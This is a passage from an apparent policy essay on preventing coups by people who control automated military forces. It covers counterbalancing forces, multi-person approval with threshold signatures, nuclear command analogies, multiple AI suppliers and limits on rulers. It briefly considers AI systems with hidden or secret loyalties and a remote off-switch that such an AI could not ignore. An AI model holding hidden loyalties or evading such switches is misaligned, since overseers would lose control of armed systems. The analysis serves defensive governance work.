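The rise in attempts could make the ruler less safe for a while. As an invented example, suppose he faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so his yearly chance of being overthrown is 2 percent. A new force doubles the chance of an attempt for one year and permanently cuts the success rate to 30 percent. His risk rises to 2.4 percent in the first year, then falls to 1.2 percent a year. In this example, the ruler benefits from the new force only if he stays in power through the first year.

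Rulers often create a new force when they already expect a coup, so the force may not have caused the extra attempts. The Strategy Bridge noted that De Bruin acknowledged her data could not rule this out.

Dictators who divide their forces risk retaliation from the army. In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2025, Kyzym proposes that they manage to do it after a coup has failed. Kyzym tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing how counterbalancing changed after failed coups with how it changed in countries that had not had one. Failed coups led to more counterbalancing, though the effect was moderate. In Turkey, one of the article's two examples, the government used an emergency decree to move the gendarmerie and the coast guard fully under the interior ministry within two weeks of the failed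 coup of July 2016.

Kyzym's study measured whether rulers counterbalance after a failed coup, not whether counterbalancing protects them. But it suggests that many new forces are created soon after a coup attempt, which makes the rise in attempts that De Bruin found harder to interpret. The rise may overstate the harm a new force does, because these rulers were already in danger. But if the army is too weak to retaliate after a failed coup, creating a rival force in quieter times could be riskier than the average suggests.

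The type of force may also matter. In De Bruin's data, coup attempts became more likely after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, but showed no statistically significant change after rulers created presidential guards or militarized police. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Modibo Keïta in Mali built a militia and was overthrown. But Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana was also overthrown after he built up a presidential guard. Four cases are too few to show which kind of force an army will tolerate, and none of these forces was automated.

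The worst outcome is a war between the forces. De Bruin estimated that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. She expected this to be most likely where several independent forces are based near the centre of power. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but she found in her book that an armed counterweight made them more likely to do so.

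The book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. The first, in 1963, removed President Juan Bosch without bloodshed. In April 1965, officers who wanted to bring him back overthrew the government in Santo Domingo. Forces based at San Isidro, outside the city, attacked them, and the fighting became a civil war in which the United States intervened. Resistance makes a coup more likely to fail, but it also made this one much bloodier.

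A counterweight can become a danger even when no failed coup triggers it, as happened in Sudan. Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from the army. The Rapid Support Forces helped the army remove him in 2019, and the two forces went to war in April 2023.

### Machines as counterweights

An automated force might not resist a coup. The human counterweights De Bruin studied fought mainly because their members had something to lose, and a drone squadron has no jobs or pensions to protect. It will stay on the ground unless someone orders it to stop the coup or its designers have prepared it to recognize one.

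Separate software would still make a coup harder, because plotters would have to break into each system. But this obstacle is closer to the coordination problem, which De Bruin found less important. A government that bought ten independent drone forces and left them all to wait for orders would have reproduced only the less effective part of counterbalancing.

The simplest way to keep the other half is to give each force a human commander who would lose from a coup and can order the machines to move without permission from the centre. But each commander could also use that force to start a coup, so a ruler might accept this arrangement reluctantly. Designers could instead program each force to resist if it detected a coup, but they would have to trust the software to identify the lawful government. If two such forces disagreed, they might start fighting before any person understood why.

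Forethought tentatively suggested a rule under which fully autonomous weapons would operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. Only human soldiers would be allowed to deal with a human insurrection. If the rule held, plotters could not use the weapons against citizens and would still have to persuade soldiers. The army would have to keep enough soldiers to handle an insurrection, which would reduce the savings from automation. The rule could fail if a plotter caused the weapons to misidentify citizens as foreign troops.

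None of this evidence shows that divided forces would stop a self-coup. De Bruin wrote that her book is about traditional military coups, mostly in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. A presidential guard that would fight a rebellious general might also help the president close the legislature.

### Requiring several people to approve an order

Split authorization divides control over a single force, so it could apply to a president as well as to a general. Suppose five people hold keys to a command system. During a coup, each has an independent 20 percent chance of giving in to threats. During a real emergency, each has an independent 20 percent chance of being unreachable, perhaps because he is on a plane or dead. The government has to decide how many of the five must approve an order.

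| Approvals required | Chance that plotters get enough | Chance that a genuine order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |

With five holders, each extra approval required to stop plotters also makes it easier to block a lawful order. The right number depends on which mistake is worse. If coups and emergencies are equally likely, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three when a false order would do more than four times as much harm as a blocked one. Requiring all five makes sense only when a false order would do more than 64 times as much harm. A government might reasonably require four approvals to send troops into its own parliament and one to shoot down a missile.

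Adding more key holders can reduce both risks. If five of nine must approve, the chance of capture and the chance of a blocked order both fall to about 0.02. But nine people take longer to reach than five, and the improvement depends on the holders being independent. If all nine spend the crisis in the same bunker, one group of soldiers may be able to threaten them all.

Dividing control protects less against a self-coup if the president can appoint loyalists to the positions that share it. Suppose three of five holders must approve an order, and two are loyalists who will approve anything. The president then needs only one of the other three. If each of them would independently give in to pressure with probability 0.2, his chance of getting enough approvals is 0.49, compared with 0.06 if all five were like them. If he can also dismiss a holder and name a replacement immediately, he can install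 a third loyalist without threatening anyone.

Key holders can also approve a false order in good faith. All five may see a fake attack on the parliament on the same hijacked map and agree to send the drones. Five approvals based on one source of information are little better than one. Shanahan described a similar danger in nuclear decisions, where leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see, and warned that people tend to trust machines too much under stress. Giving some holders a separate source, such as an officer at the scene with a telephone, would probably help more than adding a sixth key.

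The approvals also have to be hard to fake. If a central computer counts them and then signals the machines to proceed, a plotter who controls that computer can report five approvals when there were none. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way around this in 1979. Two points are needed to determine a straight line. If the secret key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person holds one point on the line, any two of them can work out the key, while one alone learns nothing about it. A curve that takes three points to determine requires three people, and so on.

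With Shamir's method, whoever controls the computer that reassembles the key gets the whole key. Later methods, called threshold signatures, let the required number of people sign an order together without assembling the key. Each vehicle can then check the signature itself, so there is no central count of approvals to attack, though the vehicles' software could still share a flaw.

### The nuclear comparison

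Nuclear planners have worked on this problem for decades. They want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise. Peter Feaver called the conflict between these goals the always/never dilemma. According to Shanahan, the official American requirements are that nuclear command be "assured, timely, secure, survivable, and enduring", and these conflict in the same way. Locks and extra approvals make command more secure, but they can also make it less timely, and an enemy's first strike may kill the people who have to approve.

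The United States has settled the conflict differently at different levels. At the top, nobody else has to agree to the president's order. Lower down, a squadron of Minuteman missiles has five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two, and a launch needs votes from two of the five crews. This rule protects against a single rogue crew, but it can't stop a president, and two crews could launch even if the other three refused. In the table above, a two-out-of-five rule is strong on "always" and fairly weak on "never", as one would expect from planners who feared that a Soviet attack would destroy some of the launch centres.

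Nuclear rules transfer only partly to an army's command system. A nuclear weapon can serve its purpose while locked for fifty years, so the delays from its locks matter little in peacetime. A command system for drones and vehicles might send thousands of orders a day, and an army that needed three signatures for each would lose to one that didn't. The rules transfer best to orders that are rare and very dangerous, such as moving armed machines into the capital or changing whose orders they accept.

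In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions. Countries have therefore been most cautious where the stakes are highest, but this is weak evidence of how they will use AI in their conventional forces. He also noted that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and that many others feed into them. With so many systems, it is hard to be sure which depend on which, even in the most carefully guarded part of the military.

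### What it would cost to divide control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended three safeguards that would divide control of an automated force. No one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup, several independent suppliers should provide it, and several officials should approve major orders to it.

#### Limits on one person's force

An army could limit what a single person can command by keeping its existing hierarchy and putting each small group of autonomous weapons under a junior officer. A general who wanted to use a thousand drones would then have to go through officers who could refuse. The army would need to keep paying and training them, and they would add minutes in combat because each has to receive the order, understand it and pass it on. The delay matters most against an enemy whose drones don't depend on a chain of officers.

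Joint operations would suffer if the limits led to rivalry. Sudduth gave the example of Muammar Gaddafi, who built a large parallel security apparatus and restricted joint training between the branches of Libya's forces, which then fought badly against Chad. But officers who each control a few drones can still train together under a common plan, so limiting the force one person controls need not do as much damage as Gaddafi's policy did.

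It is hard to determine how much force is enough for a coup because the answer depends on how the other forces would respond. A commander with a fifth of the machines may be harmless if the other forces would resist, but Davidson has suggested elsewhere that a tenth may be enough if they would stay idle. A cautious government could give each of twenty commanders a twentieth of the force, but any two of them could still reach a tenth by working together, and there are 190 possible pairs. De Bruin observed in her book that plotters who can coordinate widely beforehand may not need visible troop movements and can simply announce that they have taken power.

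#### Several suppliers

Adding a second supplier can reduce the risk of losing most of the force much more than adding a third or fourth. Suppose two suppliers each equip five of the ten forces, and each supplier's product has an independent one in ten chance of falling to plotters. The plotters get a majority only if both products fall, which has a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a single supplier. With five suppliers that equip two forces each, the probability is still about 0.009. But if one supplier equips six forces and another equips four, the plotters need only the larger supplier's product to get a majority, so the risk returns to 0.1. A government that diversifies by giving a second company a small contract may therefore gain almost no protection.

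More suppliers also give plotters more targets. The chance that they capture at least one supplier's product is 0.19 with two suppliers and 0.41 with five. The extra suppliers therefore help only if the other forces resist, as in the example of the ten forces.

The main drawback of having two systems is the expense, because the government has to pay for development twice, stock two sets of spare parts and train mechanics on both. Testers who already struggle to assess one system's cyber security would have two to assess. Orders need not be slower, but the systems have to exchange data if the forces are to fight together. The connection between them is then a shared component. Designers can limit the damage by allowing positions and warnings to cross it but not orders. A false position could still mislead forces using the other system, as the coast guard's map did in the earlier example.

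Suppliers that look separate on paper may also depend on the same things. Two companies can buy the same chip, use the same free code library or host their software in the same data centre. Forethought therefore wanted different AI projects, and not just different manufacturers, to provide the AI that designs and controls the weapons. Projects of similar ability could also check one another's systems for hidden loyalties. If a government merged all advanced AI development into one national project, this safeguard would largely disappear, however many companies assembled the robots. Davidson and his colleagues acknowledged that a single project might reduce other dangers, such as theft by foreign spies and a race that leaves too little time for safety. They advised against merging unless it was necessary for such reasons.

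#### Several officials

Requiring several officials' approval costs less than a second supplier but takes the most time. Davidson and his colleagues proposed that larger changes to the forces' objectives should need more people's approval, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Under this plan, officials would approve an operation once and its commander would then direct the drones without asking again, so most of the delay would come before the battle. A judge would be far too slow for an air attack but might have time to consider a plan to patrol the capital during an election.

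Requiring approval could also complicate joint operations if each service insisted on its own key, because a single admiral could then hold up the army. A common panel for all the services would avoid that, but plotters would have fewer people to win over. The obvious weakness is collusion, since three officials who agree on a coup can authorize it through the proper procedure. They face the recruitment problem described earlier, but it may be easier to overcome because they know one another and have good reasons to meet.

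Forethought also suggested an off-switch for autonomous weapons that people could use remotely and that did not depend on the AI's own judgment, so a secretly loyal AI system could not decide to ignore it. The switch would be cheap compared with a second supplier, but plotters could also use it, as they could any means of halting the machines. Giving each force its own switch, with different holders, would limit how much any one holder could shut down.

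### Why a ruler would accept limits on himself

Rulers have often been willing to divide their armies because the separate forces still answered to them. Requiring several officials to approve an order is much less attractive to a ruler because it can bind him too. If he has any thought of staying in office illegally, he has good reason to refuse, and he may not have to admit his motive. He can say, often truthfully, that approval takes time and that voters chose him, not the officials whose approval he would need.

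Requiring several approvals stops a president from acting alone, but it also makes him less worth kidnapping. When he alone can command the machines, plotters need to threaten only him. If he would give in with probability 0.2, like the key holders above, that is also their chance of capturing the force. Requiring three approvals out of five lowers it to 0.06.

Most democratic leaders also expect to leave office. A president who removes the limits now may be succeeded by an enemy, who would then command the same machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain this using the veil of ignorance, an idea best known from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Under that uncertainty, even powerful people have reason to want protection, because somebody else may end up controlling the army.

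Real leaders know more about their prospects than people behind a veil of ignorance would. The argument is weak for a dictator who expects to die in office, because he knows he will control the army. It is strongest in a democracy with close elections and no automated force yet, because neither party can be confident of controlling the force first. Once the force is in service, the party in power has much more to give up.

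Some limits are easier to remove than others. A president can change an internal policy with a signature, while repealing a law takes a legislature that may disagree. A limit also lasts longer if removing it would take power away from other people. A legislature that holds one of the five keys will probably fight to keep it, and an opposition party that receives regular reports on the system will probably fight to keep receiving them. Forethought added that efficient safeguards are harder to attack, because a leader can't easily claim that a two-minute check is making the country lose the war.

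Forethought also counted contract terms among the limits that a government cannot change alone. Those terms now look like a weaker limit in the United States than they did in 2025, because the June 2026 memorandum described earlier directs agencies to stop suppliers from withholding systems the military depends on.

A rule is also weak if the person it binds can change it alone. If an order needs four approvals but a software update that abolishes this requirement needs only the defence minister's, plotters will target the update. Changes to the list of key holders, the number of approvals and the software that checks them should need at least as many approvals as the most dangerous order. A waiting period of a few weeks before a change takes effect would give legislators and courts time to object.

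No such rule can stop a leader with enough support and patience. But Davidson and his colleagues argued that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they already had the means but would not spend years acquiring them. A president who would have to replace three key holders, rewrite the software and wait a month may never begin, and a determined one would still have to do much of this where others could see it.

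The limits are probably in most danger just after a coup has failed. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, studied how dictators concentrate power at such moments, when they have both a reason and an opportunity to take it from their allies. Together with Kyzym's result, this suggests that rulers who survive a coup may divide their forces further while taking more personal authority over them. After a failed coup in a country with an automated army, the ruler could plausibly say that one of the key holders had been in the plot and demand all five keys for himself.
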